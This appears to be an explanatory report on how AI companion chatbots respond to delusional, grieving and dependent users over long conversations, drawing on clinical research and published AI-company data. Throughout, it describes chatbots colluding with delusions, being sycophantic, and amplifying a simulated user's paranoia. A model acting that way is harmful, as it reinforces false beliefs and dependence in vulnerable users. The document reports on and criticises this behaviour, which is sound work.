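# How an AI companion should respond to a grieving or delusional user over months

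## AI companions, their memory and the people at risk

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a continuing personal relationship, or one that a person has come to use that way. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which writes its replies a fragment at a time. Researchers often borrow an older definition that also includes robots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition, which describes a companion as an agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users".

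Replika and Character.AI are two of the most popular AI companion apps. Replika gives each user one companion with a name and an avatar, while Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, many of them written by other users. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux* that many people now also go to general assistants such as ChatGPT for company and emotional support, and that a person's use can change over time. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a funeral notice in March may be saying goodnight to it in May. Published estimates of how common this kind of use is range from 2% to 24%, which is so wide that the studies are probably not counting the same thing.

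Personal advice is a larger category, and asking for it is one way people come to use chatbots as companions. Requests for life advice make up 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of them are about relationships, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) explains that an employee gave the document to the New York Times and that OpenAI has not published the numbers. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions between 2023 and 2026. It also analyzed about 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 volunteers and found that people often didn't realize they were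 treating chatbots this way.

### How a companion produces a reply

The model does not change as a person talks to it. Its parameters, the numbers that training fixed, are the same after the thousandth message as before the first. What changes is the text it receives. Everything it can take into account when it writes its next reply has to fit into its context window, and for each turn (one message and its reply) the product's software fills that window afresh, usually with:

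1. The operator's instructions, or "system prompt", which the company running the product writes and the user normally doesn't see. They set the companion's name, manner and limits.
2. Persistent memory: information about the user that the product stored in earlier sessions, a session being one continuous conversation.
3. The current session so far, both the user's messages and the companion's own replies.
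4. The user's new message.

The model then writes the reply that best fits all of that, and the software adds it to the session, so the next turn begins with a slightly longer history.

Simple software is enough to give an AI companion memory across sessions. Hwang and colleagues built a companion for their study using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a system prompt a few sentences long, beginning "You are an AI companion." They stored each participant's chats on a server. From the second session on, the software added the earlier conversations to the prompt so that the bot could pick up where it had left off. Commercial products may store short notes about the user instead of whole transcripts, but the principle is the same.

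The window has a limit, which Hwang and colleagues set at 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 24,000 English words. That is plenty for a weekly chat, but heavy users produce far more. Allan Brooks's three or four weeks of delusional conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, one of the best-documented cases, produced a transcript of over a million words. Adler (2025) read it with Brooks's permission and notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that it is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. A history of that size would fill the study bot's window about forty times over. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense something, and whatever it drops no longer affects the reply, even if it was the only message in which the user mentioned a previous hospital admission.

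Earlier messages shape later ones because the model treats them as a pattern to continue. If a conversation has treated it as settled for two hundred turns that the neighbors are listening through the wall, a reply that accepts this fits the pattern better than one that doubts it. The companion's own replies are part of the pattern too, so once it has agreed, that agreement stays in the context for every later turn.

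Dohnány and colleagues tested this feedback loop in a small simulation. In 300 conversations of ten turns, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user who hadn't been invited to a team lunch and another played the chatbot. A third copy scored each message for paranoia on a scale of 1 to 10. Paranoia in the user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (a regression coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia also predicted the user's (0.37), even after the researchers controlled for how paranoid each side had already been. They call this bidirectional belief amplification. The study is only a proof of concept, because no human took part and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It does support the claim about the chatbot's side of the loop, since the chatbot's replies drifted toward what the user had expressed.

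A new session would break the loop if it started from nothing, but persistent memory often carries information over from earlier sessions. Suppose the software saves the note "user's brother is poisoning her food" after a bad night in January. When she asks for a dinner recipe in April, the software adds the note to the context window with her question, but without the doubt or distress of the original exchange. The model can't tell from the note alone whether the poisoning was real or something she feared.

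### Sycophancy

AI companions would put vulnerable users at less risk if they pushed back more. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a model's habit of putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy, and traces it partly to training on human ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. Sycophancy includes more than compliments. A companion is also being sycophantic when it agrees with a grieving man that he should have saved his wife. After OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, it admitted in a statement, reproduced in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that the update had ended up "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

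OpenAI said in an earlier explanation of the withdrawal, which Georgetown Law also quotes, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One agreeable reply to a shaky idea may do no harm, but a run of them goes into the context window, and each makes the next more likely.

### Who is at risk

Three groups of users concern clinicians and developers most.

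Bereaved users talk to the companion about their loss, sometimes every night. Most grief eases with time, but some people develop prolonged grief disorder, in which grief stays intense and disabling for much longer than usual.

Delusional users hold a false belief that evidence doesn't shift, for instance that they are under surveillance or have a mission to save the world. Some were ill before they used a chatbot, but others apparently weren't. Brooks, for example, had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). He broke free of his delusion with help from a second chatbot, Google's Gemini. The press calls such cases "AI psychosis", but "AI-associated delusion" is a more careful term because it leaves the cause open.

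Dependent users find it hard to cut back their use of the companion, and that use damages their relationships, health or ability to meet their duties. The amount of use alone is a poor guide to dependence, since a housebound person may talk to a companion for hours and be better off for it.

One person can be grieving, delusional and dependent on a companion at the same time. A widow might start talking to a companion because the house is quiet, come to believe that her husband is answering through it, and stop seeing the friends who tell her otherwise. The conversations become precious to her because of the delusion, and as she grows dependent on them, she loses the people who might have noticed that something was wrong. A reply that suits one of these conditions can be wrong for another. Warm reminiscence about the husband is ordinary comfort for a mourner, but someone who believes he is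 speaking through the companion will take it as evidence that he is.

### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the largest-scale estimates. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave no figure for bereaved users.

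Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first percentage amounts to 560,000 people. By September 2026 the user count had reached 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
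|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the 2025 rates still hold, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. The company has changed its models since then, and it warned at the time that the estimates might change materially. Some people may also be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 usage study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The method in that footnote counts separate logins and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts can count as two users. The rows also overlap, because one user can show both signs.

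False alarms also inflate the number of cases detected. OpenAI explains that its detection has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. If 100 people in a million have a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 healthy people and at most the 100 sick ones. Missed cases lower the count, since someone who never mentions the delusion to ChatGPT won't be detected.

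OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.07% of users. If those users write about as much as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages shows such signs, and if they write more, the proportion is lower. A system that judges their messages one by one will therefore probably find that most look ordinary.

These figures can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill or made an existing illness worse. In a population this size, some people would be psychotic or manic in any given week even without chatbots. Illness can also increase use, since a manic person who hardly sleeps has more hours to fill. OpenAI had no comparison group and did not report whether the signs appeared before or after the heavy use. Talking to ChatGPT may still strengthen a delusion that began elsewhere, but the weekly count would be the same whether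 or not it did.

More recently, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. An automated classifier, which the researchers checked against human labels, found severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependency in 1 in 2,500. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, a category that includes Claude confirming delusional beliefs.

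That last figure, which works out at 0.08%, isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not they did. A man who opens a new chat every night for a month adds thirty conversations to a count like Anthropic's, and the classifier rates each one separately. In the underlying paper, Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

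### Why months differ from a single reply

Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief changes their circumstances, and the new circumstances then reflect the distortion. If a woman accuses her sister of spying, the sister may stop calling, which leaves the woman more time for the companion and looks like more proof. Repetition alone can also compound the effects, on a smaller scale. Reassuring an anxious person once is kind, but doing it forty times a week can make them dependent on it.

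People's view of the companion also changes. Hwang and colleagues had 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talk to the plain study bot once a week. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their perceptions of the two began to converge from the third week, after only three or four short conversations. The participants already had companions and may have carried the habit over, 26 of them had dropped out by the fourth week, and the month-long study doesn't show what would happen over a year.

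Developers also cannot count on users to complain when things go wrong. In Anthropic's feedback data, users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them. Approval fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, but it stayed high when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it.

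Morrin and four colleagues (2026) generalize these observations in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health. They argue that risk tends to accumulate gradually and seldom arrives at one tipping point. Harm can therefore develop without a single message that a safety filter would stop. A user may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little besides the chatbot, while every reply, read alone, looks acceptable. Most safety tests grade a final response, often after one turn and seldom after more than a handful, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin compares this approach to an alcohol program that enrolls only people who are visibly jaundiced.

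Part of the case is technical. Models can perform worse as the text in the context window grows, an effect known as context rot, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. This may be fixable, since OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of deliberately difficult long conversations. The other part of the case concerns the user, who has been through 399 turns by turn 400 even if the model behaves as well as it did on turn 1.

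The evidence for the human half is weaker. The article makes an argument and reports no new patient data. The cases it cites came to light because they ended in death or breakdown, and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. It mostly covers days and weeks, so applying it to a companion that someone keeps for a year is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Morrin also doubts that better reading of transcripts would settle the matter. Two people can write nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is close to crisis, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin therefore asks researchers to measure the person as well as the text: how certain they are of the belief after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how much they want to keep talking, and how they slept that night.

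## Validation: acknowledging a feeling without agreeing with a belief

Suppose someone writes to an AI companion: "The neighbors have put microphones in my walls. I've hardly slept since Sunday and I'm scared." The companion can answer in four basic ways.

| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Collusion | "That's awful. They must have planned this for weeks. Look behind the sockets first, and write down everything you find." |
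| Confrontation | "There are no microphones. This is a delusion, and you need to accept that." |
| Evasion | "Sounds like a rough week! Did you ever finish that jigsaw?" |
| Acknowledging and exploring | "It must be exhausting to feel this scared in your own home. I don't have any reason to think someone has bugged your walls, but I'd like to understand what's been happening. What did you notice first?" |

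Collusion treats the delusion as true, while confrontation tells the person flatly that it is false and presses them to give it up. Evasion changes the subject. The last reply validates the fear by acknowledging it as real and understandable, but makes clear that the companion doesn't share the belief. If the reply ended after its first sentence, it would still be kind, but the user would have to guess what the companion thought about the microphones.

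In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) say that chatbots too often collude with delusions. They want chatbots to validate the emotion without endorsing the improbable belief. Their paper is a commentary, not an experiment, but the advice follows from several decades of clinical work on how to talk to people with delusions.

### From avoiding delusions to examining them

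For much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists saw little point in discussing a delusion with the person who held it. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the benefit of implementing 'motivation modification' prior to 'belief modification'*, Dugdill (1997) traces this view to early definitions of delusions as beliefs that no argument could shift. Some theorists warned that correcting a delusion could make the patient's personality disintegrate. The usual advice was to avoid discussing the delusion's content and to tell the patient early that they had a mental illness.

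In practice, this often meant evasion. McCabe, Heath and colleagues (2002), in *Engagement of patients with psychosis in the consultation*, recorded 32 outpatient appointments between psychiatrists in London and people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. The patients kept trying to talk about their experiences. The doctors hesitated, answered questions with questions and, when relatives were in the room, sometimes laughed. One man explained that people hated him and that he felt unsafe in the street. The doctor took notes, said nothing for seven seconds and turned to the man's mother. As the appointment was ending, the man asked why nobody believed him when he said he was God, and the doctor replied, "What should I say now?" and laughed.

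Cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis (CBTp) offers an alternative. Its main aim is to reduce distress and help people get on with their lives, whether or not they give up the belief. Turkington and Siddle (1998), in *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*, compare the therapist and patient to two researchers testing one explanation after another. The therapist begins by asking when the belief started, how strongly the patient holds it and what they feel and do because of it, and contradicts nothing at this stage. If the patient pushes for a verdict, the therapist can say "that is a possible explanation, but could it be anything else?" Several techniques follow:

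- Peripheral questions ask about practical details at the edge of the belief, such as how a surveillance device might work.
- In reality testing, the patient checks a prediction between sessions.
- Inference chaining asks what it would mean to the patient if the belief were true. In one example, a patient who claims to be the queen of Spain eventually explains that a queen wouldn't have to take any more abuse.
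- Socratic questioning follows the belief to awkward conclusions, for instance by asking the queen when her coronation was. Turkington and Siddle save this for late in therapy, when the patient has already begun to doubt.

Turkington and Siddle describe a man, David, who had believed for more than 20 years that the Mafia was watching him. He said cars made U-turns when he approached, or flashed their lights to signal that he was there. His therapist asked him to look out for such cars with a nurse, and he was puzzled that they were rare and mostly easy to explain. He began to lose conviction and agreed to take medication, but he then became depressed because his life seemed to have very little meaning without the Mafia, and the therapist had to treat the depression too. Six years later the delusions had not returned, though Turkington and Siddle can't tell whether the talking or the medication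 was responsible.

The order of the questions also matters. The psychologists Chadwick and Lowe, whose method Dugdill describes, challenged the least important evidence for a delusion first to avoid reactance, the tendency to hold an opinion more firmly when someone attacks it. Conviction fell in 10 of their 12 patients. Therapists may also be able to use the patient's own reasons for doubt, since research described in Psychiatric Times suggests that most delusional patients have at least one before anyone encourages them to question their belief.

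### How well the therapy works

Since 2002, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, has recommended CBTp for people with psychosis. The average benefit is modest. *Effectiveness of Cognitive and Behavioral Interventions in the Treatment of Schizophrenia* brings together earlier meta-analyses, seven of which measured the effect of CBT on positive symptoms, which include delusions and hallucinations. The median reduction was 0.31 standard deviations, with estimates ranging from zero to 0.48. At the median, the average treated patient would have milder symptoms than about 62% of the comparison group.

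Researchers have argued about that range for years. Critics such as Jauhar and colleagues, who published a meta-analysis in 2014, think supporters have overstated the benefit. Supporters reply that the trials combine different symptoms and different versions of the therapy, and that the therapy works better for delusions than for hallucinations.

Newer programs that target what keeps a particular delusion going, such as worry or poor sleep, look stronger. The Feeling Safe trial (Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compared one of these programs with befriending, which offers supportive company without working on the delusion. The program reduced conviction in persecutory delusions by 0.86 standard deviations more than befriending did. The trial ran at a single center, and Medicom Publishers quotes an editorial that called the advantage "moderate in terms of clinical significance". Befriending is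 the closest thing in this research to a warm, attentive companion, so the result suggests that warmth alone falls well short of what treatment can achieve.

People also respond more differently than averages suggest. *Theory driven psychological therapy for persecutory delusions* sorts patients by how their conviction changed over 19 sessions. One group's conviction began at about 95% and stayed above 90%. Another's fell from around 90% to 15%, but was still at 80% after nine sessions. If skilled therapists can need that long, a companion shouldn't expect one good reply to change anyone's mind, and it shouldn't press harder when the reply doesn't work.

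### Advice for people who aren't therapists

A companion is more like a friend than a therapist, so advice written for friends and relatives may fit it better. In *Psychosis* (2019), Mental Health First Aid International advises the public to acknowledge that the experience is real to the person "without confirming or denying" it. A helper might accept that the person hears voices and add, "but it's not like that for me". The organization recommends using the person's own words or neutral ones, such as "your worries about your safety", and avoiding the word "psychosis". It also advises against arguing or reasoning with the person about the delusion, or pretending to agree with it.

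This last instruction conflicts with CBTp, in which reasoning about the delusion is a large part of the treatment. The difference makes sense because a therapist has training, weeks of preparation and a patient who has agreed to look at the evidence, while a friend who starts questioning the person about the delusion has none of these.

The first-aid advice rests on expert opinion. Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, asked two panels to rate 515 pieces of advice. One panel was made up of professionals, and the other of people who had experienced psychosis or cared for someone who had. Fifty-nine people completed all three rounds, and the researchers kept the 325 items that at least 80% of each panel considered important or essential. They didn't test whether following the advice helps. The panels also disagreed about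 whether a helper should drop a topic that is distressing the person, which matters for a companion. The people with personal experience wanted helpers to do this, but the professionals rejected it, and one commented that the person might need to voice the distress.

*Responding therapeutically to disturbing beliefs* (Lakeman, 2003), a short handout for mental health workers, may be the most practical model for a companion. In its example, a patient says that worms are eating his brain. The worker first repeats this as the patient's statement ("You say you have worms eating your brain"), then gives their own view, explaining that they can't see any worms and that the tests didn't show any. Next, the worker guesses tentatively at how the patient must feel, asks whether the guess is right, and finds out what has helped before. A companion could do all of this without debating the evidence,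 as long as it didn't claim to have seen test results.

### The argument for acknowledging without agreeing

The argument has four premises:

1. The feeling is real, whatever caused it.
2. Acknowledging the feeling need not strengthen the belief.
3. Confrontation can end the conversation or harden the belief.
4. Silence about the belief can pass for agreement.

If they all hold, a companion should acknowledge the feeling, make clear that it doesn't share the belief, and not press the point.

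The feeling itself is hard to dispute. As Lakeman points out, someone who mistakes a shadow for an intruder may be anxious all the same. But a real fear can still be out of proportion to the danger, and wording meant as sympathy can imply that the fear is justified. If a user fears hidden microphones, "anyone would be terrified" suggests that the microphones are there, while "you sound terrified" describes only how the user seems to feel.

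An experiment with healthy students offers indirect evidence on whether acknowledging a feeling strengthens the belief, though it mainly tested their willingness to accept treatment. Lüllmann and Lincoln (2013), in *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, had 79 students imagine that someone was following them and tracing their phone and internet connections. Each then met a "clinician" in a white coat. She told half of them that the belief wasn't real and was a symptom of mental illness. With the others, she showed understanding for their feelings and mentioned that she sometimes felt watched herself. The researchers call this validating the belief, but she validated the students' reaction to it. This second group was more willing than the first to accept psychological therapy, or any treatment from that clinician, and equally willing to take medication.

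Seven participants, however, felt that the understanding clinician had confirmed their paranoid thoughts. Lüllmann and Lincoln consider this less harmful than offending a patient. That may be right for a first appointment with a doctor who will see the patient again and can correct the impression, but it's less reassuring for a companion that might send a hundred such replies in a month. The study didn't measure whether anyone's conviction rose, but in the therapy trials, many patients' conviction falls during months of sympathetic conversation. Acknowledging feelings is therefore compatible with recovery, although those patients were also examining the belief with a therapist.

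The evidence that confrontation hardens beliefs is weaker than its reputation suggests, and comes largely from a small 1978 trial by Milton, Patwa and Hafner, which Dugdill summarizes. In one group, the therapist insisted that the patient's beliefs were false and unsupported, starting with the most strongly held. In the other, the therapist started with the weakest belief and encouraged the patient to develop alternative explanations. Immediately after treatment, average conviction had dropped slightly in both groups, although four of the seven confronted patients held their beliefs more strongly than before. Six weeks later, average conviction had dropped significantly further in the group that explored alternatives.

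Seven patients is a very small sample. If four became more convinced while the group average fell, the other three must have improved by more in total than those four got worse. The two methods differed in both tone and the order in which they tackled the beliefs, so the trial can't show which difference mattered.

Recordings of ordinary practice support a milder version of the claim. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 14 first meetings at a hospital in Rome and found 296 passages in which a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. Psychiatrists questioned the belief in about 40% of these passages and explored the patient's emotions in only 8%. Questioning sometimes put patients on the defensive. One patient felt responsible for other people's bad luck. When a psychiatrist asked whether there was any chance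 of being wrong, the patient answered, "I am not wrong at all." The researchers didn't follow up to see whether such exchanges did lasting harm.

*Delusions* (1982), an article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, argues that confronting patients with reality can help, depending on how understandable the delusion is given the patient's life, how convinced the patient is, how far the delusion has developed, and the diagnosis. Dugdill notes that the article supports this with only brief case material. But the factors it lists are a better reason for caution than the 1978 trial, because a companion seldom knows a user's diagnosis or life story well enough to judge when confrontation might work.

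The claim that users take silence as agreement has the least direct support. The clinical research shows that evasion fails, but apparently because patients take silence as doubt. *Training to enhance psychiatrist communication with patients with psychosis* reports that patients tend to notice the avoidance, and some ask directly, "Do you believe me?" McCabe and Priebe add in *Communication and psychosis* that avoiding the subject early on seems to lead to open disagreement later.

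People expect a psychiatrist to be skeptical, though, while a companion that has agreed with everything for months has given its user no reason to expect that. Its silence about a belief is more likely to be taken as agreement, and it also leaves the belief unopposed in the context window. Briefly saying that it sees things differently helps with both problems, but a companion that has already endorsed the belief for weeks also needs to correct its earlier replies.

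### Three objections

Feelings and beliefs can be hard to separate. Someone who writes "I'm scared because they're watching me" is presenting the fear and the watchers as a single fact. A companion can still acknowledge the fear and treat the watchers as the person's account by replying, "You're scared, and it seems to you that they're watching." This works for fear because fear is unpleasant whether or not the danger exists. It's harder with feelings that make sense only if the belief is true, such as guilt over an imaginary crime or joy at being chosen to save the world. Telling the joyful user "How wonderful for you" would endorse the mission. The companion might do better to ask how they have been sleeping and what they plan to do next, and to say plainly that it doesn't see the evidence for a mission.

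The belief may also be protecting the user from something worse, which is Lakeman's main reason for advising against confronting delusions directly. David became depressed as his delusion receded. A companion that can't tell what a belief is protecting the user from has reason to go slowly, but that doesn't justify agreeing with the belief.

Another objection is that a companion isn't a therapist and has no treatment plan. Turkington and Siddle want full therapy to be supervised, with weekly 45-minute sessions and a keyworker who can help with experiments in the community. David, who had once stabbed an elderly neighbor he took for a conspirator, had a nurse beside him when he checked the passing cars. If a chatbot suggested at midnight that a user test a belief about the neighbors, the user could go to their door.

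This is a reason for a companion not to use Socratic questioning, assign homework or try to work through a delusion step by step. It can still be honest and kind, which requires no license. Developers can't assume that a therapist is providing the treatment a companion shouldn't, because fewer than 2% of the people whom community mental health teams support in England have received any of the psychological therapies that NICE recommends, according to National Health Service data. It makes sense for a companion to act like a well-informed friend who asks what happened, admits to seeing it differently and encourages the person to talk to a doctor they trust.

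The hardest objection to answer is that users may remember the sympathy and forget the disagreement. A person told "I can see how frightening this is, but I don't think anyone is listening" may remember only that the companion understood. *Belief Revision and Delusions* describes an experiment by Moritz and Woodward that makes this plausible. They showed people a picture piece by piece, so that what first looked like a fish turned out to be a mermaid. As the fish became less likely, delusional patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings of it less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did. The pictures had nothing to do with delusions, but the same habit would make a correction count for less than the sympathy around it. Users can also reread the sympathetic part of a chat whenever they like.

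Developers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Putting the disagreement in the same sentence as the sympathy makes the two harder to separate. A companion can also ask how sure the person is, from 0 to 100, much as therapists do, and ask again another day. Asking may itself help, since Turkington and Siddle cite a 1979 study in which merely interviewing patients about their delusions produced surprising drops in conviction. If the number keeps rising despite careful replies, the conversations aren't helping and the person needs help from someone else.

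### OpenAI's sample reply

In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of how it trains ChatGPT to reply. After many earlier messages, a user writes that a vessel hovered above their house, that planes and jets are targeting them, and that "they" are stealing thoughts and inserting new ones. The user begs for help making it stop.

ChatGPT begins by thanking the user for explaining how they feel and says it wants to take this seriously because they are clearly scared. This acknowledges the fear without accepting the reason for it, as the first-aid guidance recommends.

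ChatGPT then denies the belief. It introduces the denial as something to say "clearly and gently", but "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" leaves no room for discussion. Mental Health First Aid International advises neither confirming nor denying a delusion, and a CBTp therapist wouldn't contradict the patient at this stage. Lakeman would have the speaker state their own view instead, such as "I can't see that". The reply isn't full confrontation, because it doesn't press the user to agree, but it soon repeats the denial, adding that the user's thoughts are "100% your own".

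Between the two denials, ChatGPT explains that people can feel targeted when they are anxious or overwhelmed, which resembles the normalizing approach that the students preferred. ChatGPT also acknowledges that what the user has noticed in the sky may still feel unusual or unexplained. This carefully separates what the user saw from the delusion, since they may well have seen a plane and the delusion is about what the plane is doing.

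ChatGPT next suggests focusing on the user, "not the lights". The first-aid advice is to keep to the person's own terms, and the user's published message mentions a vessel, planes and jets but no lights. The word may have come up in the earlier messages that OpenAI left out. ChatGPT then offers a grounding exercise in which the user names things they can see, touch and hear, breathes slowly and puts both feet on the floor. Carlbring and Andersson also recommend brief grounding techniques. Such techniques suit someone who is panicking, but if ChatGPT offered nothing else, it would be politely changing the subject.

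ChatGPT then returns to the feeling of being targeted. It tells the user that brains look for patterns when something is confusing or scary, and that this doesn't make them "crazy". It uses the word "stress", the kind of everyday language that Mental Health First Aid International recommends, but presents stress as the explanation before asking any questions. A therapist would first find out when the experiences began and what was happening at the time.

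ChatGPT then describes the experience as a possible sign of an overloaded brain, asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and gives the number of the American crisis line, 988. This follows nearly all the guidance. The reply ends by inviting the user to keep talking and asking which part feels most frightening. That question is the best line in the reply, and a therapist would probably have started with it. But the user reaches it only after more than 350 words, with headings and two lists before the suggestions about whom to call, although the first-aid advice is to communicate simply and give the person time to respond.

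The denial can be defended. The user is desperate and has asked for help, and a vague answer could leave them thinking that the aircraft might really be responsible. For paranoia, Mental Health First Aid International itself suggests telling the person that you don't see any threats. A clear statement also stays in the context window for later turns. But "I don't believe any aircraft can reach your thoughts" would be just as clear, and it would give the user a different opinion to consider instead of a ruling to dispute. That would probably be better for a companion meant to keep talking to the same person over time.

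Clinicians might not agree on whether a reply that validates a delusional user's feelings is a good one. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable. Those conversations involved suicide and emotional reliance as well as delusions, so agreement on validating replies could be higher or lower. Some agreement would also occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many replies the clinicians approved.

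Even at face value, these figures mean that two experts disagreed about roughly one reply in four. A model trained to match the average clinician's verdict will therefore give some replies that a competent psychiatrist would reject. A single overall score also won't show whether the experts disagreed about a flat denial, a missing question or something more dangerous. If raters judged separately whether a reply acknowledges the feeling, endorses the belief and makes the companion's own view clear, their ratings would at least show what they disagree about.

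## Grief: supporting a bereaved person from the first weeks into the second year

A companion has to avoid endorsing a delusional user's false beliefs, but a bereaved user is usually right about what has happened. How the companion should respond to grief depends largely on how long ago the death was. "I can't believe he's gone" is an ordinary thing to write two weeks after a death. If the same person still writes it every night fourteen months later, they may have a disorder that therapists know how to treat.

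### Grief, depression and prolonged grief disorder

Ordinary grief can look alarming. People sleep badly, lose their appetite, can't concentrate and long for the person who died. *Managing Grief and Bereavement* (Khanna, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for primary care doctors, adds that many people feel they are getting worse about four to six weeks in, around the time relatives go home and the loss sinks in. Grief tends to come in waves, which a birthday or a song can bring on. The waves weaken with time, and most people never need professional help.

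Depression after a loss is a different condition from prolonged grief, though the two often occur together. *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) separates them by what the pain is about. Someone with prolonged grief yearns for the dead person, can't stop thinking about them and struggles to accept the death, while someone with depression feels low about everything, takes little pleasure in anything and often feels worthless.

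Khanna and colleagues describe a teacher whose 28-year-old daughter had died in a car crash three weeks earlier. She cried for hours, slept badly and said she wasn't sure she would recover. Because she had been depressed before, her doctor sent her to a psychiatrist. But she didn't blame herself, and she still had energy and could concentrate, so she saw a grief counselor instead of starting antidepressants. Her symptoms resolved over the next three months.

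Two manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR, define prolonged grief disorder. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Treml, Linde and colleagues, 2024) sets out their criteria side by side.

| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Grief has lasted atypically long, and more than 6 months at a minimum | The death was at least 12 months ago (6 for children and adolescents), with symptoms nearly every day for the last month |
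| Core symptom | Longing for the dead person or persistent preoccupation with them | The same, to a clinically significant degree |
| Other symptoms | Intense emotional pain, such as sadness, guilt, anger, denial or numbness, with no required number | At least three of eight: feeling that part of oneself has died, disbelief, avoiding reminders, intense emotional pain, difficulty resuming life, numbness, a sense that life is meaningless, intense loneliness |
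| Effect on life | Significant impairment | Significant distress or impairment |
| Norms | Grief clearly exceeds what the person's culture or religion would lead one to expect | The same |
| Exclusions | None listed | Another disorder, a substance or a medical condition explains the symptoms better |

The two definitions of prolonged grief disorder also measure time differently. DSM-5-TR counts from the death, while the wording of ICD-11 suggests that the grief itself must have lasted six months. Treml and colleagues surveyed 1,062 bereaved people in Germany and found that 4.7% met the DSM-5-TR criteria and 5.4% met the ICD-11 criteria. The ICD-11 figure rose to 6.8% when the researchers counted six months from the death instead. Longing alone was a poor guide to the disorder, since 23% of the sample often longed for the person who had died but only 9% often had trouble functioning because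 of the loss.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* gives a higher range, 4% to 15% of bereaved adults. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, puts the rate at 3–4% in representative samples and attributes much of the difference between estimates to how studies recruit participants. He cites a review of 24 studies in which the rate was 16% in studies that used volunteers and other convenience samples and 5% in those that sampled at random, probably because people in severe grief are more willing to take part in research about it. People who talk to a companion about their grief every night are similarly self-selected, so the rate among them may well be above 5%.

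### Facing the loss and rebuilding a life

Two ideas guide most current advice on grief. One is the dual process model, developed by the psychologists Stroebe and Schut, in which healthy grieving alternates between two kinds of coping. In loss-oriented coping, a widow cries, yearns for her husband or looks through his photographs. In restoration-oriented coping, she learns to do the tax return he always did, or goes out with a friend and forgets about him for an hour.

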